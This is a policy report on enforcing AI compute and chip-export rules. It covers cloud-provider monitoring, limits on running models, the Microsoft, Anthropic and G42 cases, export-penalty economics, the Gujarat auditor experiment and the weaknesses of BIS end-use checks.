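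The operator can make the classifier more or less sensitive. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a provider, which would rather not bother legitimate customers. A government that relies on providers to classify jobs should therefore choose the setting itself, or at least find out what it is.

Both teams also disguised some of their training runs, and their classifiers did worse on some of the disguises. The teams ran all the jobs themselves, so nobody yet knows how well such a classifier would detect training by a customer with a large budget and a strong reason to hide it.

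A provider that wants to conceal its own training is harder to detect than a dishonest customer, because the provider controls the software that reports the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) starts from the premise that current chips offer few readings an outsider can trust. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't depend on the provider's software, but someone has to install it and protect it from tampering.

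### What the customer's code and data would show

Even a perfect classifier would identify the type of computing but not its purpose. A drug company and a weapons programme that each trained a model on protein data could produce nearly identical power readings.

Providers learn what customers use computing for mostly from what the customers tell them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared use with its business records, so that a biology laboratory renting an unusual amount of computing would have to explain why. They rate this check as weak, because a front company can declare a business that fits. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount of computing. A cap on quantity could miss those uses completely.

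The better evidence is in the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to read unless the customer agrees, the system needs maintenance, or the law compels it. Few companies would put medical records or trade secrets on a cloud if its owner looked through them. But much of this restriction comes from contracts, which a legislature can override. Heim and colleagues point out that laws on child sexual abuse material already require providers to detect and report it.

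Confidential computing might let a customer prove one fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. The chip runs the job in a protected area and issues a signed statement about it, for example that the developer ran a required safety test. But the protected area would also prevent the provider from inspecting the job directly. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered the technique promising but not yet proven in commercial use for this purpose.

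*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what states would need to verify rules about models, data and code. The customer would declare its jobs, and a checker would rerun parts of them on a trusted computer to see whether the results matched. The checker would then compare the declared jobs with everything the data centre had done. If power readings implied 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the declared jobs added up to 2 × 10²⁵, a third of the computing would be unexplained. Compute accounting is therefore also useful for enforcing limits on what computing is used for. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make such a system work. But many of its parts do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and until that changes, they expect violators to be able to get around the technical parts.

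### Why limits on running models are harder

All the thresholds Ansari compares in *Beyond Training* count the computing used in training and ignore inference. A developer can improve a finished model's results by letting it reason longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Ansari's example is a capability that would need 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it used more computing on each answer. The second model would be a factor of ten below the European threshold.

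Regulators could try to cap inference as well, but a cap low enough to cover a single eight-chip server would also cover a great many ordinary businesses. Models produce text in tokens, which are usually a little shorter than words, and each token takes roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At 10 percent utilisation, one eight-chip server could generate about 4,000 tokens a second with this model, or about 126 billion a year, enough text for about a million novels. Over that year it would perform 2.5 × 10²² operations, one four-hundredth of the European threshold.

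It is also harder to tell who is responsible for a request to a finished model than for a big training run. The customer behind a training run is usually a known company that has committed to months of rental. Requests arrive in huge numbers, many from other programs, and the cloud provider's customer is often a company that serves the model to others. Even if that company is honest, one of its users may not be. The company could inspect every request, but this would intrude on users' privacy far more than noting that a developer had started a training run.

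Shutting down a running model may achieve little, because copies of it can run without exchanging data. If one provider closes the account, the customer can start another copy elsewhere, and a small enough model will run on a home computer. A shutdown can also hurt bystanders, such as a hospital that depends on the service, so a provider would want stronger evidence before shutting down a model than before pausing a training run.

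Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing inference and found that some commercial technology already existed for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's terms of service forbid customers to use its cloud, Azure, for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, as the company's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). Although Microsoft was enforcing its own rule, the case is a good test of how much a large provider can learn about a customer's purpose.

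Microsoft had already investigated once, and announced in May 2025 that an internal review and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms (Microsoft, 2025). It cautioned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds. Those limits don't explain what the first review missed, because the data was reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres in the Netherlands.

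In the second review, investigators read Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but again didn't open the ministry's files. They found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

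Microsoft knew how much data it was storing, since it bills for storage, but people outside the company had to explain what the recordings were. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), leaked company documents put the Israeli military data on the Dutch servers at 11,500 terabytes, although it was unclear whether all of it belonged to this unit.

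Some employees may have known more than headquarters did. The head of Microsoft Israel left after an investigation into the office's work with the ministry (Globes, *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*). The Decoder, citing Globes, reports that the company looked into whether the office had been open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Microsoft has since promised to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). An employee with such a clearance may know what a military customer is doing but not be legally allowed to tell headquarters.

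Disabling the services was easier. But Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions press reports that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, which The Decoder names as Amazon Web Services. If the ministry did move it, Microsoft's decision may have done little beyond ending the company's own involvement. It is very hard for one provider alone to meet Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper should stop misconduct regardless of where else the wrongdoer could go.

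Microsoft is also tightening its reviews before it signs national security contracts, and it has opened a channel where employees can report concerns anonymously. Both should help it learn what customers use its services for without reading their files. Given how this case came to light, more information from people seems likelier to help than better hardware readings.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

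In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and said it had no plans to do either. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

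Anthropic's case reversed the roles in delegated enforcement, because the firm had written the rule and the state was the customer. Anthropic could refuse to sell, much as Microsoft did, but the government could retaliate with powers that no private buyer has. Once a model is running on a classified network, its developer probably sees very little of what the military does with it.

Suppose the United States promised other countries that it would keep AI out of fully autonomous weapons. A supplier's contract that banned this use would be a real obstacle to breaking the promise while the contract lasted. But the government could press the supplier to drop the ban, or switch to a supplier that never asked for one, so it can't credibly delegate the job of restraining itself to its own suppliers.

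### G42's assurance framework

G42, the Emirati company that the US government has allowed to buy advanced Nvidia chips, is closer to being a delegated enforcer, because it has to apply US government conditions to the people who use its data centres. According to The National (2026), G42 announced a framework on 23 February 2026 for showing that it applies them.

G42's announcement describes a system that would continuously show where the American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The chips would run inside G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which screens staff, restricts access, and monitors and logs activity. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, a company press release, says G42 had this environment approved under BIS guidelines. The Emirati government presents such arrangements as part of its assurances to Washington. The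 UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists a 2024 assurance agreement, tied to Microsoft's $1.5 billion partnership with G42, among the commitments that should give American regulators confidence.

A data centre operator can record location and access and keep logs with existing technology. The promise to verify authorised use is much more ambitious. G42 intends to track computing cryptographically at the level of "tokens", a word it doesn't define. If G42 means the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, the system would measure inference more directly than billing records can. But it would still show only how much a customer used a model, and the purpose would be as hard to see as it was for Microsoft.

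G42 would also run the machines that produce the evidence, so a method like Rahman and Tajdari's would need chip-level protections that G42 can't switch off. G42 promises auditability and "structured engagement channels" with regulators, but it doesn't name an auditor. The February announcement was a statement of intent, and in September Avellar and Grunewald still described the framework as under development.

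## When a firm will enforce rules against its own sales

A chip seller that turns away a doubtful buyer gives up the profit on the order without compensation. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a potential offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. On that view, a firm refuses a doubtful order when the expected penalty is larger than the profit. Few companies make this calculation explicitly, but it gives a rough idea of how large a penalty must be for refusal to make financial sense.

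### The 35 percent threshold

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls lets the government fine a violator up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page puts the dollar figure at $374,474 after inflation. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that the figure did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the official price data. Twice the price of an eight-chip AI server exceeds that figure, so the maximum fine for illegally selling one is twice its value.

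Suppose a chipmaker gets a $100 million order from a buyer it is sure is a smuggler, and 70 percent of the price is profit, which is roughly Nvidia's gross margin in recent years. The chipmaker stands to gain $70 million, and the largest civil fine is $200 million. The expected fine reaches $70 million only if BIS has a 35 percent chance of catching and fining the company. If the chance is any lower, making the sale pays. For any order:

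break-even chance = profit margin ÷ penalty as a multiple of the price

A 35 percent chance of a fine would be hard for BIS to achieve. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose investigators discover 40 percent of diversions, trace half of those back to the chipmaker's sale, and can prove in half of the traced cases that the chipmaker knew. The chance of a fine is then 10 percent, and the penalty would have to be seven times the price to deter the sale. Deterrence is weaker still when the chipmaker is unsure about the buyer. If it thinks there is an even chance that the buyer is honest, the break-even chance doubles from 35 to 70 percent.

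However, when chips are scarce, a chipmaker that refuses an order loses less than the profit on it. If another buyer is waiting for the same chips, the refusal only delays the sale. At 10 percent interest, a three-month delay on a $100 million sale costs about $2.5 million, and a 1.25 percent chance of the maximum fine would outweigh that. This is probably the most important correction to the 35 percent figure, and it suggests that chipmakers will be strictest during a shortage and most tempted to break the rules during a glut.

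Fines based on the price also weigh more heavily on firms with thin margins. The margins for the server builder and the reseller here are only illustrative:

| Seller | Profit as a share of price | Break-even chance if the fine is twice the price | If the fine is four times the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | 70% | 35% | 17.5% |
| Server builder | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Reseller | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |

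Much of the smuggling seems to happen at resellers, though by this measure they should be the most careful firms in the chain. One reason is that smugglers pay extra. A buyer who offers 30 percent above the usual price raises the reseller's margin from 5 to about 27 percent, and the break-even chance to about 13 percent. Another reason is that a small reseller can close down before it pays a fine.

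The last column shows the effect of a bill in Congress that would raise the maximum fine to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, according to *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853*. In testimony that the Department of Commerce (2026) published in February, BIS's head of enforcement told Congress that the present fines "are not enough" and that violators were exploiting the agency's limited staff. Doubling the fine halves the break-even chance, but BIS could do the same under the present maximum by catching twice as many violators.

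### Prison, export bans and future licences

Violators risk criminal penalties as well as civil fines. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $100 million order. But a convicted company also forfeits the proceeds of the illegal sale, and the employees who approved it can go to prison, even though most of them would receive little of the $70 million.

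BIS can also ban a company from exporting. Other businesses are forbidden to take part in export transactions with a banned company, so it cannot ship through a partner. For a chipmaker with $100 billion a year in foreign sales at the same 70 percent margin, a one-year ban would cost $70 billion in profit. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that would cancel the profit on the smuggler's order.

The threat of a ban should be enough to make a company like Nvidia enforce the rules, provided it believes the government would carry it out. The government has reason to hesitate. In April 2018 the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from American suppliers, and ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened on its behalf, and the department lifted the ban in July after a settlement. Banning Nvidia's exports would do far more damage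 to the American economy than banning ZTE's purchases did, so smaller companies have more reason to take the threat seriously.

A firm that sells controlled goods also needs BIS's goodwill for its next licence application. This should make large exporters careful, but Applied Materials, an American maker of chip factory equipment, had applied for more than 1,100 licences and still broke the rules. Reputation probably matters less in this trade than in most, because honest customers care more about getting chips than about their supplier's compliance record, and a smuggler may prefer a supplier known to be lax.

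### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Cadence, an American company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty to selling to a Chinese military university that bought under an alias. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* puts the criminal penalties at nearly $118 million and the civil penalties at over $95 million, for a total of just over $140 million after each agency credited payments made to the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *ORDER RELATING TO CADENCE DESIGN SYSTEMS* values the 56 sales and loans at about $45.3 million.

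Applied Materials paid the full civil maximum in February 2026 for sending equipment through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). Two German companies paid much less in proportion. The engineering firm Exyte reached a settlement (Edwards, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*, 2026), and Bosch was penalised for supplying Huawei (Morales, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, 2026).

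| Company | Value of the goods | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of the value | Break-even chance at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $45.3 million | Over $140 million | 3.1 | 23% |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252 million | 2 | 35% |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 | None |
| Bosch | $72 million | $36 million | 0.5 | None |

"None" means that a seller with a 70 percent margin would still profit even if it were certain to pay the fine. Exyte and Bosch surely had lower margins on what they sold, so their penalties may well have exceeded their profits. Those settlements would therefore do less to deter a chipmaker.

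Exyte got a lower fine partly because it reported itself. Such discounts encourage self-reporting, since a company that expects the maximum penalty whatever it does has little reason to come forward. But they also lower the expected penalty for a company that plans to confess only if it thinks investigators are close.

Penalties also come years after the sale. Applied Materials shipped the equipment in 2021 and 2022 and settled about four years later. At 10 percent annual interest, a $252 million penalty due in four years is worth about $172 million at the time of shipment, or 1.4 times the value of the goods.

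In a joint statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said that monetary penalties in export cases are eighteen times higher than under the Biden administration. That is hard to reconcile with the known cases. Supply Chain Dive notes that Seagate, a maker of hard drives, paid $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that would be $5.4 billion. The departments must be using some narrower comparison, which they don't explain.

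The same statement counts seventeen defendants in six investigations into chip smuggling. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) describes one recent case, in which prosecutors accuse the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China. In the Super Micro case, one of the three men, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Wally Liaw, the Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty.

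The defendants in these cases appear to be brokers, small traders and individual employees. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia, and BIS doesn't seem to have announced a penalty against any major chipmaker or server builder for smuggled AI chips. This may mean that those companies obeyed the law. Either way, they have had little direct experience of being penalised over AI chips, and they may think a penalty is unlikely.

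The joint statement contains one hint that detection affects whether a firm refuses to sell. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and according to the statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June, though Teter dated the block to October. Nvidia attributes the decision to its own suspicions, but those suspicions and the investigators' request could both have contributed.

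### Sales staff, compliance staff and the profit on an order

The model treats a company as one decision-maker, but the person who wins an order and the one who should block it usually have different jobs and pay. At Cadence, sales staff in China earned commissions for meeting quotas. In May 2015 the head of sales there told colleagues to use the university's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was too sensitive. Employees kept the customer's identity from compliance staff, who had emailed everyone about the university's listing the day it happened.

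A fine that Cadence's shareholders pay ten years later would do little to restrain a salesman who gets his commission this quarter. Companies can give salespeople more reason to follow the rules by paying commissions only after the compliance staff approve a sale, or by taking them back if the sale turns out to be illegal. Cadence's American lawyers found the warning signs in 2020, after a change in the rules led them to investigate customers more thoroughly. They stopped sales to the alias, but Cadence then agreed to transfer the contracts to a closely connected company.

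The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *ORDER RELATING TO APPLIED MATERIALS INC. AND APPLIED MATERIALS KOREA* describes how the company's own trade compliance staff began planning the Korean route in spring 2020, before BIS restricted SMIC. When the restrictions came, a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. The company applied for licences to ship directly, but it feared losing business to foreign competitors while it waited. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, estimates that $1 billion a year in business was at stake.

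By that measure, even the maximum penalty was only about a quarter of one year's sales to the customer. The trade group had also misread the law. It thought that assembling the equipment in Korea made the equipment a foreign product, but that test comes from customs law, and the export regulations don't use it. A firm that is honestly mistaken isn't comparing a fine with a profit. But the mistake was very convenient, and a company with less to gain might have asked BIS first.

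Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would create a compliance post, according to EconoTimes. The officer will report to both the chief executive and the board. The reporting line to the board is the more useful one, because the chief executive is also responsible for sales.

### Refusing lawful customers and flooding the regulator

Low penalties can make firms sell too freely, but high penalties can make them turn away honest customers. Suppose a reseller with a 5 percent margin expects a penalty of four times the sale price if it is caught selling to a smuggler, and thinks BIS has a one-in-four chance of catching such a sale. It will lose money, on average, by serving any customer with more than a 5 percent chance of being a smuggler. If it refuses twenty customers just above that threshold, about nineteen of them will be honest.

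Whether that is excessive depends on the harm one smuggler can do. If a single diverted shipment would change what a foreign military can build, losing nineteen sales may be justified. But the reseller isn't weighing that harm, and it doesn't bear the nineteen customers' losses. The flat ban that some chip sellers have reportedly placed on renting to Chinese firms may be an early example of this.

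Firms can also protect themselves by reporting everything. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled this problem for banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the government. A bank monitors its customers and judges how suspicious each transaction is, but it can't prove to the government that it looked carefully. If it doesn't report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, it pays a fine. Banks therefore file reports as insurance, and larger fines lead them to report transactions that look less suspicious.

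In the extreme case, the bank reports every transaction. The government then learns no more than if the bank had reported none, because the reports no longer separate suspicious customers from ordinary ones. The bank also has less reason to watch its customers, since it will report them anyway.

Very heavy fines can sharply reduce the number of smugglers BIS investigates, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose BIS can investigate 100 reports a year and picks them at random. With moderate fines, sellers send 200 reports, 40 of them about real smugglers, and BIS investigates about 20 of those smugglers. With very heavy fines, sellers send 5,000 reports, 50 of them about real smugglers, and BIS investigates about one. Good sorting software would improve on random picks, but the sellers who know which reports are serious have little reason to point them out.

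Takáts found American banking data consistent with the model, since fines and reports rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell. This evidence is suggestive at best, because other things changed in the same period, including the government's priorities after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts proposes lower fines and a small fee for each report to discourage banks from filing needless ones.

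With chips, the problem for now is mostly refused customers, but Cotton's bill would add a duty to report. A report that particular chips are missing is at least more specific than one that a customer seems suspicious.

Heavier penalties also don't deter a company that doesn't know the rule exists. Coastal PVA, a small California firm that BIS penalised in 2026 for sales to SMIC, had no formal export compliance procedures, according to Kharon, and told BIS it hadn't known the sales were illegal. Training would have helped it more than a larger fine. But Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), writes that the Commerce Department stresses enforcement while engaging less with industry. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* likewise finds that government training has slowed as penalties rise. Firms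 that are unsure what the rules allow and afraid of the fines are the most likely to refuse lawful customers.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

A government that can't raise the chance of detection itself may require firms to hire auditors. Applied Materials must have its compliance programme audited for two years as part of its settlement. But an auditor who depends on a firm for fees has much the same conflict of interest as a seller who depends on a customer for orders.

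The best evidence on this comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

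The researchers worked with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
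- Engineers from independent institutions repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings at the plants, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also had independent engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a mixture of soot and dust in the air, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made up numbers that would pass.

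Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report that a plant met a standard when it didn't. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully about the plants under the new system. Their training and equipment were the same in both cases, so the difference came from who chose and paid them and whether anyone would check their reports.

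The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another), and the plants that had polluted the most made most of the reduction. These plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

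The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show cleanly how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central payments might get weaker results. Random assignment would also have done little good if the regulator had ignored the reports.

A much larger but less controlled study found a similar pattern. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the same supplier before, and when the team had less experience or training. The study did not assign these conditions at random, so suppliers that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. But the finding about payment is fairly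 convincing when combined with the Gujarat results.

Chip audits are harder to back-check than the pollution audits in Gujarat. A second engineer could return to a chimney in Surat and measure roughly the same smoke, but an auditor who returns to a warehouse a month later may find that the servers have lawfully moved. A back-check would therefore have to follow the first visit quickly and compare serial numbers on working machines, using methods described in the next section. For any audit of a chip seller, a foreign government can easily ask who picked the auditor, and the Gujarat result gives it a reason to do so.

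### The government's share of chip sales

The state that supervises these firms can also have a stake in their sales. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China, in return for licences. Both were weaker chips made for the Chinese market. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, he set the government's share at 25 percent.

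In January 2026 the administration turned this share into a 25 percent tariff on chips of this class. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they enter the United States for testing before going to China, so the government can collect the money as an import duty. The change matters because lawyers had questioned the earlier arrangement on the grounds that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

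The tariff gives the government a financial reason to license more of Nvidia's sales. A 25 percent tariff on $1.8 billion of sales would raise $450 million, as much as the administration has requested for BIS's entire 2027 budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS officials don't profit directly from the licences they grant, but they work for a president who has presented the payments as a success.

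Smuggled chips, however, bring the government no revenue. A Treasury that wanted to raise the most money would license generously and pursue smugglers hard, because each smuggled H200 might otherwise have been sold legally and taxed. The revenue share therefore threatens the strength of the pledge more than its enforcement. Other governments have more reason to worry that Washington will set licence conditions to maximise tariff revenue than that it will ignore violations for the sake of the tariff.

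### Trump and the reinstatement of Jensen Huang

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board cited input from the US government when it concluded that his return posed no risk to national security. The Korea Times says Trump's intervention cleared the way, and Trump has acknowledged that he intervened partly because the stock market was falling. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom and had attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago.

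None of this shows that anyone has interfered with an investigation. The Justice Department, which answers to the same president, has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness in the Megaspeed case. A donation to a president's building project isn't evidence of a bargain either, though it would be better if the heads of regulated companies didn't make such donations.

The president helped bring back Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, partly for the sake of share prices, and this weakens the threat of heavy penalties. Nvidia is unlikely to fear an export ban from the same government, because a ban would hurt those prices far more than Huang's departure did. If Nvidia discounts the possibility of a ban, it still has to weigh fines, prosecutions of individuals and the chance of detection. Fines are the weakest of these deterrents for a chipmaker with a 70 percent margin.

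### Whether commercial success helps enforcement

Defenders of chip sales reply that profits and enforcement support each other. A successful chipmaker can afford lawyers, investigators and tracking software, whereas a struggling one will cut them first. Sales also keep foreign buyers dependent on American chips. A Chinese developer that runs on Nvidia's hardware needs Nvidia's software updates and next generation of chips, so Nvidia can threaten to withhold them. Nvidia and Washington lose that leverage if the developer switches to Huawei.

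The penalty cases partly support the point about money. Profits can pay for a compliance department, but they don't determine what the company asks it to do. Coastal PVA had no compliance procedures, and Cadence had lawyers who eventually found the problem. But Applied Materials had revenue of $25.8 billion in 2022, and its large trade department helped design the illegal route.

The argument about dependence has a similar weakness. As a buyer purchases more from Nvidia, Nvidia gains more power over it but also loses more by using that power. SMIC once called Applied Materials its most important business partner, so Applied Materials had about as much leverage over a Chinese customer as any American supplier could have. It kept shipping because it feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors.

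For now, Nvidia would lose little revenue if it gave up its licensed H200 sales to China. China accounted for about 13 percent of the company's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

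## Checking the firms' work with inspectors, auditors and location signals

Fines deter a chip seller only if somebody finds the missing chips. In the United States that job falls mainly to BIS, whose officers visit buyers abroad to carry out what it calls end-use checks. Before a shipment, they can make a pre-licence check to see whether the buyer is genuine. Afterwards, they can make a post-shipment verification to see whether the buyer is keeping the goods where it said it would and using them as declared.

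### The inspector general's two audits

BIS checks very few shipments. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks against 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or 0.0097 percent.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
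|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

These figures cover all exports, not just AI chips. The chance that BIS will check a shipment of Nvidia servers may well be higher than 0.0097 percent, because BIS specialists pick out shipments that look risky. But the smugglers in the best-known cases allegedly sent their chips through Southeast Asia, which the audit did not cover.

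The findings on follow-up are more damaging than the low rate. Of the 642 checks in those five years, 99 were still open in BIS's case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, although BIS's guidance gives specialists 10 days to submit a good result and five to submit a bad one. As a result, BIS failed to start preliminary investigations in five cases, and in 13 it left the Chinese parties off the watch list it uses to screen future exports.

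BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The case system can't send reminders, so supervisors have to open the records one by one to find overdue checks. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations and plans to replace the system.

The 23 missed checks involved goods worth $1.75 million in total, about the price of four or five eight-chip AI servers, so they probably allowed few AI chips to be diverted. But an agency that loses track of 23 of its own visits will also struggle to notice inconsistencies in a chip company's reports.

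A second audit, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026), examined how BIS chose what to check in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS was then trying to stop goods from reaching Russia and Belarus through other countries. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know or use the agency's main guidelines for picking high-risk shipments. One searched 12 months of records and another searched five years. The specialists relied heavily on manual searches and spreadsheets to go through millions of shipping records, and did not document why they chose one shipment over another.

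Officers completed 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in those two years. They rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. The other 94, about one in seven, were "unverified", meaning the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not be found. BIS had opened 290 cases about these exports and closed seven. A case generally takes four or five years.

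The May audit also describes a weakness that more staff would not fix. Before a visit, specialists notify the foreign government, the company or both. Honest companies need some notice so that someone can let the specialists in, but it also gives smugglers time to prepare, as the men in the Super Micro case allegedly did with their replica servers.

Before these audits, in December 2024, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had reported that BIS relied too heavily on chip companies to comply voluntarily and lacked the resources to check whether they did. BIS's budget was then about $191 million a year, roughly the same as in 2010 when adjusted for inflation. Congress has since raised it, and the administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would more than double the 2024 figure. More money would pay for more officers, but the June audit suggests that a working reminder system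 might help nearly as much.

### Auditors whom importers would hire

BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide. Aarne and Grunewald (2026), in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, take these numbers as a reason to have private companies do most of the visiting. Their scheme for AI chips would work like this:

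1. BIS accredits audit firms and approves each firm's plan for inspections.
2. A company that imports AI chips hires one of these firms and pays it. BIS could make this a condition of a licence, or let importers who hire an auditor skip the licence.
3. The auditor visits data centres at random, checks that the number of servers is right and examines a few of them closely.
4. The auditor reports signs of a violation to BIS, which can penalise any auditor that does not carry out its plan.

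Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited the larger sites more often. A simplified case shows where a number like that comes from. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 140 data centres, with about 7,100 chips in each, and auditors pick a site at random for every visit. They make 420 visits in six months. The chance that any one visit goes to a particular site is 1/140, so the chance that at least one of them does is:

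1 − (1 − 1/140)^420 ≈ 0.95

Auditors could visit every site in two months by working through a list, but operators would then know that a data centre that had just been visited was unlikely to be checked again for a while. Random visits keep operators uncertain, though auditors sometimes waste a visit by returning to the same site.

The formula gives the chance that an auditor visits the right building, and assumes that the auditor then notices the problem. If auditors notice only half the time, the chance of detection falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. Small thefts are even harder to spot when a smuggler leaves replicas behind. A site with 7,100 chips has about 890 eight-chip servers. If six are fakes and the auditor switches on 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is about 13 percent. Three such visits, the average for six months, would probably miss all six. If the operator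 had replaced every server, the auditor would find a fake on the first test.

Auditing would cost very little. Aarne and Grunewald put it at $2.5 million a year for each million chips, or about 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That is roughly $3,000 a visit, which seems low for sending a qualified person to test machines in a Johor data centre. But even at ten times the price, auditing would add $25 a year to the cost of owning a $50,000 chip.

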